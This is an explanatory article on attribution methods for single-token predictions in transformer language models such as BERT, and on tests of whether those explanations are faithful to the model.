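# Explaining single-token predictions in transformer language models with attention

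## What a per-token prediction is and what attention records

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that convert a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a small unit of text), and compute their outputs from those vectors. Some outputs apply to the whole text, such as the classification of a film review as favourable. Many others, called per-token predictions, apply to a single place in the text, such as the label that marks a word as a person's name, the point where an answer begins, or the next word of a reply. Explaining a per-token prediction means finding out which parts of the text it depended on, and by how much.

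Attention weights are an obvious place to look for an explanation of a prediction. The model already computes them, and for each position in the text they give a set of shares, adding up to 1, over the positions it drew on. How far they can explain a prediction depends on exactly what they measure, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### Tokens, hidden vectors and attention heads

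*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) introduced a Google model used in much of the research on explaining transformers. Its vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and it splits words outside that vocabulary into pieces, so "empower" becomes "em" and "power". The model adds position information to each token's learned vector, called its embedding, to form the first hidden vector at that position. A stack of layers then updates the hidden vectors, keeping one per position. BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, has 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 numbers.

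As a toy example, suppose a model has to label the names in the sentence "Jordan scored twice". "Jordan" may be a person or a place. The verb suggests a person, but a football report may use a country's name for its team. All numbers given for this example are invented.

Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in BERT-base. To update position $i$, a head computes

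$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad \text{head}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j W_O .$$

The head computes the query $q_i$, the keys $k_j$ and the values $v_j$ by multiplying hidden vectors by three matrices learned in training. It matches position $i$ with position $j$ through the dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$, which is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues divide this product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in BERT-base). Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, which would push the weights to extremes where training gets almost no signal. The softmax function in the first formula then makes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to 1 over $j$. Together, these weights form the attention row of position $i$. The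 value $v_j$ holds the content that position $j$ contributes, and $W_O$ maps the weighted mixture of values back to the size of a hidden vector.

Suppose that in one head the scaled dot products of the query at "Jordan" with the keys at "Jordan", "scored" and "twice" are 1.10, 1.79 and 0. The softmax turns them into a row of attention weights, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each position has its own row, so for a text of $n$ tokens each head produces an $n \times n$ table. BERT-base has 144 heads, so it produces 144 tables per text.

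BERT's attention runs in both directions. Models that generate text one token at a time mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. In such a model, the row for "Jordan" must put a weight of 1 on "Jordan" itself, and "scored" cannot affect a label computed there.

The feed-forward block passes each hidden vector through two more matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, one position at a time. Neither this block nor the normalisation step that rescales the vectors around each block moves information between positions. Attention is therefore the only route by which "scored" can affect the hidden vector at "Jordan", which is the main reason to study it. But the attention weights record only the proportions in which one head in one layer mixed the value vectors, not what those vectors contained or what later layers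 did with the mixture. From the second layer on, the hidden vector at "scored" is also already a blend of all three words. Researchers have long disputed whether such weights count as explanations.

### One output for the text, or one for each position

BERT puts an artificial token, CLS, in front of every text. To classify a whole text, Devlin and colleagues multiply the final hidden vector at that token by a learned matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each class. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that each head computes a full square table of attention weights, but only the CLS row affects the output in the one-layer classifier they analyse. With more layers, the other rows matter too, because they shape the vectors that CLS attends to in later layers.

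A per-token task applies its output layer at many positions. In named entity recognition the model tags every word, usually with BIO labels, where B marks the first word of an entity, I marks its later words and O marks words outside any entity. "Michael Jordan scored" would get B-PER, I-PER, O, and the first word of the toy sentence should get either B-PER or B-LOC. Devlin and colleagues compute each word's label from the final vector of its first piece. They add no layer to link neighbouring labels, so the other words can influence a label only through attention.

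Extractive question answering works in much the same way as tagging. The input is a question followed by a passage, and the answer is a stretch of the passage. Devlin and colleagues train two new vectors, $S$ for the start of the answer and $E$ for its end. If $T_i$ is the final hidden vector at position $i$, the start score there is $S\cdot T_i$ and the end score is $E\cdot T_i$. The model returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j\geq i$, that has the highest $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$. Each answer therefore depends on two per-token predictions, which may draw on different evidence, so a tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, explains them separately. Asked "What is important to us?", the tutorial's BERT model returns an answer that runs from "to" to "kinds", and each boundary word gets its own set of attribution scores. The one real difference from tagging is that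 the softmax for an answer boundary runs over positions instead of labels, so a token can be chosen because other positions in the passage have low scores.

Word prediction has the largest output layer, with one logit for every entry in the vocabulary. During pretraining, BERT selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask token, and predicts the originals from the final vectors at the selected positions. A text-generating model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position in the text so far. In both cases, the target position (the one whose prediction is to be explained) normally doesn't contain the word being predicted, whereas in tagging it contains the word being labelled.

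These formats need explanations of different sizes. A document classifier needs only one list of $n$ scores, one per token. A tagger makes $n$ predictions, each with its own list, so a full explanation is an $n$-by-$n$ table in which row $i$ holds the contributions of all tokens to the output at position $i$. In the toy sentence, "scored" might contribute a lot in the row for "Jordan" and very little in the row for "twice". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a similar table for generated text, where each new token has a row of scores over all the tokens before it. The scores also change if we explain a different label, such as B-LOC instead of B-PER.

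An attention head also produces an $n$-by-$n$ table, which is easily confused with the table of contributions. The attention table relates hidden vectors to each other inside a single layer, while the table of contributions relates the model's outputs to its input tokens.

### How much of a prediction comes from the token itself

Both blocks in a layer add their output to their input instead of replacing it. These additions are the residual connections:

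$$x_i^{\text{mid}}=x_i+\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{head}_i,\qquad x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i^{\text{mid}}+\text{FFN}\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right).$$

The hidden vector at "Jordan" therefore begins as the embedding of "Jordan", and later layers only add to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the vector after any layer as the initial vector plus the sum of all attention and feed-forward updates so far. This holds for recent models, which normalise the input of each block. BERT normalises after each addition, which rescales the running total. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends this sum to the output. Since the output layer is linear, the logit is also a sum, and one of its terms, the direct path, runs from the position's own embedding to the logit without passing through any head.

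In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of each attention block into a vector that came from the other positions and a vector that came from the position itself, then compared their lengths. On Wikipedia text, the other positions' share averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in the closely related RoBERTa-base. Estimates from the attention weights alone would have been 97.1% and 95.8%. The share varied widely in BERT-base, from 1.3% to 61.3%, but the trends also held on CoNLL-2003, a named entity recognition dataset.

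Those figures each describe a single block. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the accumulated effect across layers in BERT-base, based on how strongly each hidden vector responds to small changes in each input embedding. The median share from the token's own input embedding was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

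The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Part of the gap arises because even a little mixing in each layer adds up over 12 layers. Another part comes from how the studies measure contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the context's contributions and then measure the length of the total, so contributions in opposite directions cancel, whereas Brunner and colleagues measure each token's influence separately before adding, so nothing cancels. Also, 10.7% is a large share for one token in texts that averaged 58 tokens, where equal shares would be below 2%. In the last two layers, the token's own embedding was still the largest single contributor for about 70% of tokens. For 93% of the final vectors, a learned linear map could pick out the original token from among those in the same text.

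So an accurate explanation of the label on "Jordan" will often put "Jordan" at the top of the list, which doesn't much help someone who wants to know why the model labelled an ambiguous name "person". The context may still have been important. The percentages describe the make-up of vectors, and if the embedding of "Jordan" supports both labels about equally, a small addition from "scored" can determine which one the model predicts. Masked words are a special case, because the mask token has no word identity to preserve. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT mixes relatively large amounts of context into masked positions in its middle and later layers.

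### Scoring the tokens

A set of contribution scores is called an attribution. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines it for text as one score per input position for a single prediction, signed if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines every contribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the evidence. The user also has to choose the target score, the single number to be explained. Here it will be the B-PER logit at "Jordan", although the difference between the B-PER and B-LOC logits is often more useful.

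*Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining transformers, divides the methods into those that change the input and measure the effect and those that use derivatives. The two groups are closely related, since a derivative measures the effect of a vanishingly small change.

Ablation, the most direct method, removes or masks a token and measures how far the target score falls. If the B-PER logit is 3.0 for the full sentence, 1.4 without "scored" and 2.8 without "twice", then "scored" gets a score of 1.6 and "twice" gets 0.2. One weakness is that the altered sentence may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case part of the drop occurs because the input is unusual. Another is that when either of two words would be enough to support the prediction on its own, removing them one at a time shows little effect for either.

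Input gradients can be computed without removing any tokens. The gradient of the target score with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the score would change if the embedding changed slightly. An embedding has hundreds of entries, so users condense the gradient into one number per token, either by taking its length or by taking its dot product with the embedding (a method called gradient × input, which keeps a sign). One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens. But gradients can miss an input's contribution when the model's response levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from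 0 to 1.

Their remedy is integrated gradients. It collects the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example with the flat stretch, a baseline of 0 gives $x$ the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. For text, the baseline may be an embedding of all zeros or a row of padding tokens, and the scores depend on the choice.

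LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a black box. It generates many copies of the text with random tokens masked, records the model's output for each and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each token's coefficient is its score. The original method fits class probabilities. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a linear model is a more natural match for logits, which are unbounded, but the coefficients then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the model's decision.

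Shapley values come from game theory. Tokens are added to the sentence one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the target score when it is added. A token's final score is its average credit over all possible orders. To keep the calculation short, we leave "Jordan" in place and assume the logit is 1.0 when the other two words are masked. Adding "scored" first raises the logit from 1.0 to 2.8, and adding it second raises it from 1.4 to 3.0, so its average is 1.7. For "twice", the two gains are 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.3. The scores add up to 2.0, which matches the rise from 1.0 to 3.0, whereas the ablation scores added up to only 1.8. Ten tokens already have 3.6 million possible orders, so practical versions such as SHAP approximate the average.

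The methods can disagree even on trivial cases. One example is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both and inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, which limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude more generally in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method defines importance through its own choices of baseline, path or perturbation, and that none is free of assumptions.

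The disagreement is large on real models. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared how explanation methods rank tokens on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between LIME and integrated gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.29 across five datasets.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

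Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that choosing the explanation that looks most sensible when methods disagree this much confuses plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A heat map of the toy sentence with "scored" in the brightest colour would convince readers who follow sport. It would be equally convincing, but unfaithful, if the tagger had learned in training that "Jordan" is usually a surname and made no use of the verb.

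Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct outputs, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality. Nor should they use human-made correct answers, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and would fail a strict standard.

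Not everyone accepts this advice. Neely and colleagues found little agreement between methods, so they recommend trying several and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this checks plausibility. A heat map that highlights "scored" would pass the check whether or not the tagger's prediction depended on that word.

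## Choosing what to explain and how to test the explanation

A test that doesn't rely on intuition has to compare the explanation with the model's behavior. Most tests alter the input and measure how the target score changes, so the choice of target score affects both the explanation and the test result. An attribution that correctly describes the "person" logit at "Jordan" may still poorly explain why the tagger chose "person" over "place".

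### Probabilities, logits and differences between logits

Suppose the tagger can label "Jordan" as a person, a place or no entity. The table gives its outputs for the full sentence and for the sentence with one word removed. The numbers are invented and separate from the ones used earlier.

| Input | Person logit | Place logit | No-entity logit | Person probability | Person minus place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
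| Full sentence | 4.1 | 3.6 | −2 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Without "scored" | 3.0 | 3.8 | −2 | 0.31 | −0.8 |
| Without "twice" | 4.0 | 3.5 | −2 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Removing "twice" lowers both the person logit and the place logit by 0.1, so the difference between them stays at 0.5. Removing "scored" lowers the person logit by 1.1 and raises the place logit by 0.2, so the difference drops to −0.8 and the tagger switches to "place". An explanation of the person logit alone gives "twice" a little credit, even though removing it doesn't affect the choice between the labels, and misses part of the effect of "scored".

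Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect the prediction. The difference between two labels' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Probabilities ignore shared shifts too, but they flatten out when the model is confident. With two labels, a fall in the logit difference from 8 to 6 moves the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. They also lump all the competing labels together, which is easiest to see from the gradient of the log-probability of a label $c$ with logit $z_c$:

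$$\nabla \log p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_k p_k\,\nabla z_k .$$

Explaining a log-probability therefore means comparing the chosen label with an average of all the labels, weighted by their probabilities. For "Jordan", this is nearly the same as comparing person with place, because place has almost all the remaining probability. In next-word prediction, the remaining probability may be spread over thousands of words.

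Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared logits with probabilities as targets for explaining two-class text classifiers. Of the gradient methods they tried, only integrated gradients gave clearly different results for the two targets. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times a number that is the same for every token, so the ranking of tokens can't change. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and that number differs from point to point, so the ranking can change. With three or more labels, the two gradients no longer differ by a common factor, so a tagger's explanations may be more sensitive to the choice of target than these results suggest.

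### Why one label and not another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea of explaining a difference to next-word prediction. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons why the model predicted a target $t$ instead of a foil $f$, an alternative that the user picks. The ablation version is

$$S^*(x_i)=\left[z_t(x)-z_t(x_{\neg i})\right]-\left[z_f(x)-z_f(x_{\neg i})\right],$$

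where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. In the toy sentence, with place as the foil, "scored" gets $1.1-(-0.2)=1.3$ and "twice" gets $0.1-0.1=0$. The gradient versions take the gradient of $z_t-z_f$ and then condense it into one number per token as usual. The subtraction has to come first when using lengths, since the length of a difference is not the difference of two lengths.

Their main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the most credit to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, since "from" rules out every verb without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other "-ing" verbs. The contrastive explanation points to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

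Choosing a foil is therefore part of choosing what to explain. For a tagger, the runner-up label is usually a sensible foil. With "no entity" as the foil in the toy sentence, "scored" gets 1.1 and "twice" gets 0.1, but the margin without "scored" is still 5.0. The verb affects what kind of name the tagger labels "Jordan" as, but hardly affects whether it labels "Jordan" as a name at all. A foil is harder to choose from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, though the exact word may not matter much. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for common target words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils by how similar the resulting explanations were. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and their variants, so any of these foils would highlight much the same evidence about gender.

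A well-chosen contrast doesn't guarantee an informative answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied mistakes that large language models made on four benchmarks by asking why the model preferred a wrong token to a contrast token. Some mistakes were visible in a heat map of the input, and others only in an attribution graph, which also traces contributions through the model's intermediate states. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a substantial fraction of the mistakes were visible in neither. For example, knowing that a model used the right numbers from a problem doesn't reveal where its arithmetic went wrong.

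### One token, a whole entity or a whole answer

Many outputs that people want explained consist of several per-token predictions. For example, "Michael Jordan" has two labels, and a natural target for the whole name is B-PER minus B-LOC at "Michael" plus I-PER minus I-LOC at "Jordan". Ablation, gradient × input and integrated gradients are linear in the target score, so the attribution for the sum is the sum of the two attributions. This fails for gradient lengths, because two opposite gradients cancel when added but their lengths do not. A sum can also hide a conflict, since a word that pushes one label towards "person" and the other towards "place" may score near zero.

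For an answer span, the user can explain the start score, the end score or their total. The natural foil is another place in the passage where the answer might have started.

Generated text offers the most choice. Sarpong and Commey list the logit of one token, the probability of a whole sequence and the correctness of the answer as possible targets, and the units to be scored range from pieces of words to whole retrieved documents. The log-probability of an answer $Y$ to an input $X$ is a sum over its tokens,

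$$\log p(Y\mid X)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

and each term depends on the answer so far as well as on the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against what it calls the self-attribution fallacy, which is to treat credit given to the model's own earlier words as if it explained how the prompt led to the response. Suppose a model answers "Accra" in two pieces, "Ac" and "cra". A good explanation of "cra" will highlight "Ac". This is correct for the next-token prediction and useless to someone who wants to know which passage the answer came from. That person needs an explanation of "Ac", or a way to pass its credit back to the prompt.

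An explanation can also target the whole probability distribution over next tokens instead of one token's score. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) developed gradient methods for both kinds of target and tested them by removing tokens from the input. The versions for whole distributions beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of six language models and two datasets.

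### Removing the highlighted tokens

If an explanation has found the important tokens, the prediction should suffer without them and survive with little else. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into widely used tests in 2020, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use normalised versions. Let $R$ be the top-ranked tokens and $d(A)$ the fall in the probability of the original prediction when an altered input $A$ replaces the full input $X$, counting any rise as zero. Their formulas then simplify to

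$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{d(X\setminus R)}{d(0)},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=1-\frac{d(R)}{d(0)},$$

where $X\setminus R$ is the input without the top tokens and $0$ is an input with every embedding set to zero. Higher is better for both. In the toy sentence, removing "scored" lowers the person probability by 0.31. If zeroing the whole input lowers it by 0.40, comprehensiveness is about 0.78. Keeping "scored" and dropping "twice" leaves the probability at 0.62, so sufficiency is 1. In practice, researchers average the results over several sizes of $R$, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

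For generated answers, a more common measure is the top-$k$ log-probability drop, $\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\setminus R_k)$, where $R_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring tokens or sentences. This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm helps because a long answer's probability is tiny, so differences between raw probabilities would be too small to be useful.

These measures cover only the top of the list. To check the full ranking, researchers remove each token in turn, rank the tokens by how much the prediction changes, and correlate this ranking with the explanation's. A common correlation measure is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. In a long text, most tokens have almost no effect on a given prediction, so much of the correlation depends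 on how the two rankings happen to order these tokens.

The linear datamodeling score tests the sizes of the scores as well. It takes many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the tokens, runs the model on each, and compares the actual target score $f(S_j)$ with a prediction made by adding up the attributions $a_i$ of the tokens that remain:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\left(\left\{f(S_j)\right\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}a_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\right),$$

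where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Since the subsets leave out many tokens at once, this can detect evidence that single removals miss, such as two words that would each be enough alone. But it also assumes that contributions add up. If a prediction needs either of two words, or only both together, no list of scores can match it perfectly, and a low score may say more about the model than about the explanation method.

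### What can go wrong with removal tests

Like ablation scores, these tests may partly measure how odd the text becomes when words are removed. Replacing the words with a mask token or a zero vector keeps the other words in position, but fine-tuned models rarely see such inputs either. A contrastive target helps a little, because any drop shared by both labels cancels out. Some work on reading comprehension instead tests explanations on realistic counterfactuals, which replace the original words with other plausible ones.

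For per-token predictions, the tests may also remove the target token itself. The toy calculation of sufficiency kept "Jordan" in place, but a strict test of an explanation that highlights only "scored" would blank out "Jordan" and have the tagger label the blank. A token's own embedding is often the largest contributor to its label, so many methods will rank "Jordan" first. The comprehensiveness test then deletes it, the prediction collapses, and all those methods get similar scores however badly they rank the context. In question answering, deleting a word of the answer removes one of the positions the model could have chosen. It seems better to keep the target token, test only the ranking of the other tokens, and report the target token's own contribution separately.

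A third difficulty is that a test may share its assumptions with one of the methods under test. Ablation scores are almost certain to do well on ablation tests. LIME fits a linear model to the effects of random masking, which is very nearly what the linear datamodeling score measures. AT2, a method for generated answers, has a similar advantage because it learns from ablations how much weight to give each attention head. Success on such a test is still useful when the method takes much less compute than the ablations it predicts, but it isn't independent evidence that the method describes the model's reasoning.

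### Softer removal, and a correction

Zhao and Aletras tried to reduce both the unnaturalness of the inputs and the all-or-nothing treatment of tokens. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, two explanations with the same top tokens get the same result, even if their importance scores differ a lot. The soft versions of the metrics instead randomly remove entries from each token's embedding. For soft sufficiency, a token with score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 keeps each entry with probability $a_i$. For soft comprehensiveness, it keeps each entry with probability $1-a_i$, so the most important tokens lose the most entries on average.

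They judged the tests by how often each one rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text, using five attribution methods and four classification datasets. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but chance would give 50% if there were no ties. Either the tests are weak or the attributions are often not much better than random scores, and this experiment can't show which.

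Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more basic fault in the versions used for text-generating models. These versions mask whole tokens, keeping each with a probability equal to its score, and measure the change in the entire next-token distribution. A method with higher scores on average therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, an open model from Meta, random scores kept about 80 words, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and plain gradients kept about 20. (DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.) Random scores beat every established method in the comparison on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients.

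Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

All methods then keep the same expected share of the $m$ tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. With this change, random scores had the lowest average for sufficiency on both models they tested, Llama and Mistral. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, their own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average for comprehensiveness on both models.

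The comprehensiveness results are less convincing than they look from the averages. On one of the two models, Grad-ELLM's lead came entirely from a single dataset, BoolQ, where values reached 2.4. A value above 1 means that partial masking changed the output more than blanking the whole input did. Random scores still beat or equalled three of the eight other methods on each model. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that Grad-ELLM produces spread-out scores, which suit soft tests, and that it may do less well on tests that depend on a few top tokens. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the text, and the reason is unclear.

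The correction can also affect the results, because it preserves the order of the scores but not their proportions. Suppose one method gives "scored" and "twice" 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Both give "scored" four times the score of "twice". With $\pi=0.5$, the correction leaves the first pair unchanged but changes the second to roughly 0.65 and 0.35, so two explanations that agree about relative importance can get different test results.

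### Retraining on masked text

Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a model on them. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted a procedure from image classification called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It masks the 10% of tokens that an explanation method ranks highest in each example, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its performance, then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. Masking the tokens that a faithful method ranks highest should reduce performance faster than masking random tokens.

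Redundant evidence can make the basic version reject a correct explanation. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method may correctly report that the model relies on "great". Once that word is masked, the retrained model can use "liked" and do just as well, so the explanation looks wrong. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the explanations with the retrained model at every step, which should identify "liked" next. In a synthetic problem with 16 features, four of them informative and interchangeable, this recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, but the original version did not.

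They summarise each result as an area. If $p(r)$ is the performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens by importance, and $b(r)$ is the performance after masking the same fraction at random, then

$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\int_0^1 \left[b(r)-p(r)\right]dr}{\int_0^1\left[b(r)-b(1)\right]dr},$$

which they approximate from the 10% steps. Zero means no better than random, and 100% means that performance drops to its floor immediately.

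The scores varied greatly by task and model. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 56.7% on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but −27.9% on a synthetic reasoning task where plain gradients scored 34.0%. In an older recurrent network with one attention layer, attention did well on several tasks, scoring 36.5% on SNLI compared with −13.9% for integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues didn't score attention in RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to turn its many heads into one list. Most of the drop in performance usually came within the first 10% or 20% of tokens, which suggests the methods are better at finding the most important words than at ordering the rest.

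Masking can also leak the label. Because the explanations describe the evidence for the correct answer, masking removes "bad" from negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones. A retrained classifier can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, which raises its performance. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. Leakage would probably be worse for tagging. If the evidence for a person is usually the verb after the name, and the evidence for a place is the preposition before it, a retrained tagger could infer the label from the position of the mask. The procedure would also need a separate masked copy of the sentence for every target position.

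Even when retraining works, it only shows how well a method suits a type of model on a task. Someone who wants to know why one particular tagger labelled "Jordan" as a person has to assume that the retrained models work the same way as that tagger.

### Tests where the evidence is known

The tests so far have no correct explanation to compare with. Bastings and colleagues created one by planting shortcuts in the training data. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real examples, which made the datasets 20% larger. Depending on the shortcut, one token decides the label, one token decides it only if a second is present, or the order of two tokens decides it. A model trained on the original data got 50% of examples right in a test set where only the shortcut gave the answer. A model trained on the modified data got almost all of them right, so it must have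 used the planted tokens.

They then measured precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of a method's top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the shortcut's length. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go to find all the shortcut's tokens. For BERT, gradient length had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and 0.87 in the worst, while gradient × input had only 0.29 to 0.59. On a recurrent network the order largely reversed. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, while gradient length had a precision of about 0.5 on most of the datasets. Small choices also had large effects. For BERT, averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

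This is strong evidence about whether a method can find a blatant shortcut. Madsen and colleagues point out that it is weaker evidence about ordinary predictions, because a model may behave quite differently on text without a shortcut. A planted token that determines the label by itself has little in common with a verb that makes the label "person" more likely for an ambiguous name.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) brings the same approach closer to normal use. It gives a model a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. If the model would otherwise answer "Havana" but answers "Accra" after reading a passage that names Accra, the passage must have been the source, and a good explanation should highlight it. Other cases include irrelevant passages and two passages that conflict with each other. Sun's doctoral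 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this work and reports results for four explanation methods and five models. Widely used methods, including gradient-based ones, did poorly at identifying which passage the model had used. The position of the evidence and the length of the text affected all the methods.

Grammar provides another kind of expected answer. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the word that requires "themselves" instead of "herself". Yin and Neubig took 12 types of sentence pair from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and wrote rules to find the deciding word in each. They scored explanations partly by mean reciprocal rank, the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the first deciding word in the explanation's ranking of words. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar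 open model, contrastive explanations generally did better than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage was usually greater when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

But a model might predict "themselves" correctly without using the word that determines it grammatically, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test. The test also favours contrastive methods, since each pair of sentences differs only in the feature that the contrast isolates. And one of the rules looks mistaken. For the pair "Even these trucks have often slowed" and "Even these trucks have ever slowed", it marks "even" as the deciding word, although both sentences contain it. "Ever" is ruled out because the sentence lacks a word such as "not", and scores for the words present can't highlight a missing one.

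### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods rarely point to the same tokens, so agreement between them can't replace these tests. Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement between LIME and integrated gradients, also included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace a position back to the input. On DistilBERT, its rank correlations with five attribution methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across five datasets. These figures are for predictions about whole texts and may differ for predictions of single tokens.

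Closely related methods agreed most. Integrated gradients had correlations of 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which builds on it to approximate Shapley values, and DeepLIFT had correlations of 0.45 to 0.60 with Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The correlation between DeepLIFT and LIME was never above 0.16. Two methods may therefore agree only because they make similar calculations.

Some of the disagreement may come from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two BERT-type classifiers for such biases, such as ranking commas and full stops, or words at particular positions in the text, as most important. A method with a bias like this will disagree with others in a predictable way, whatever the model does.

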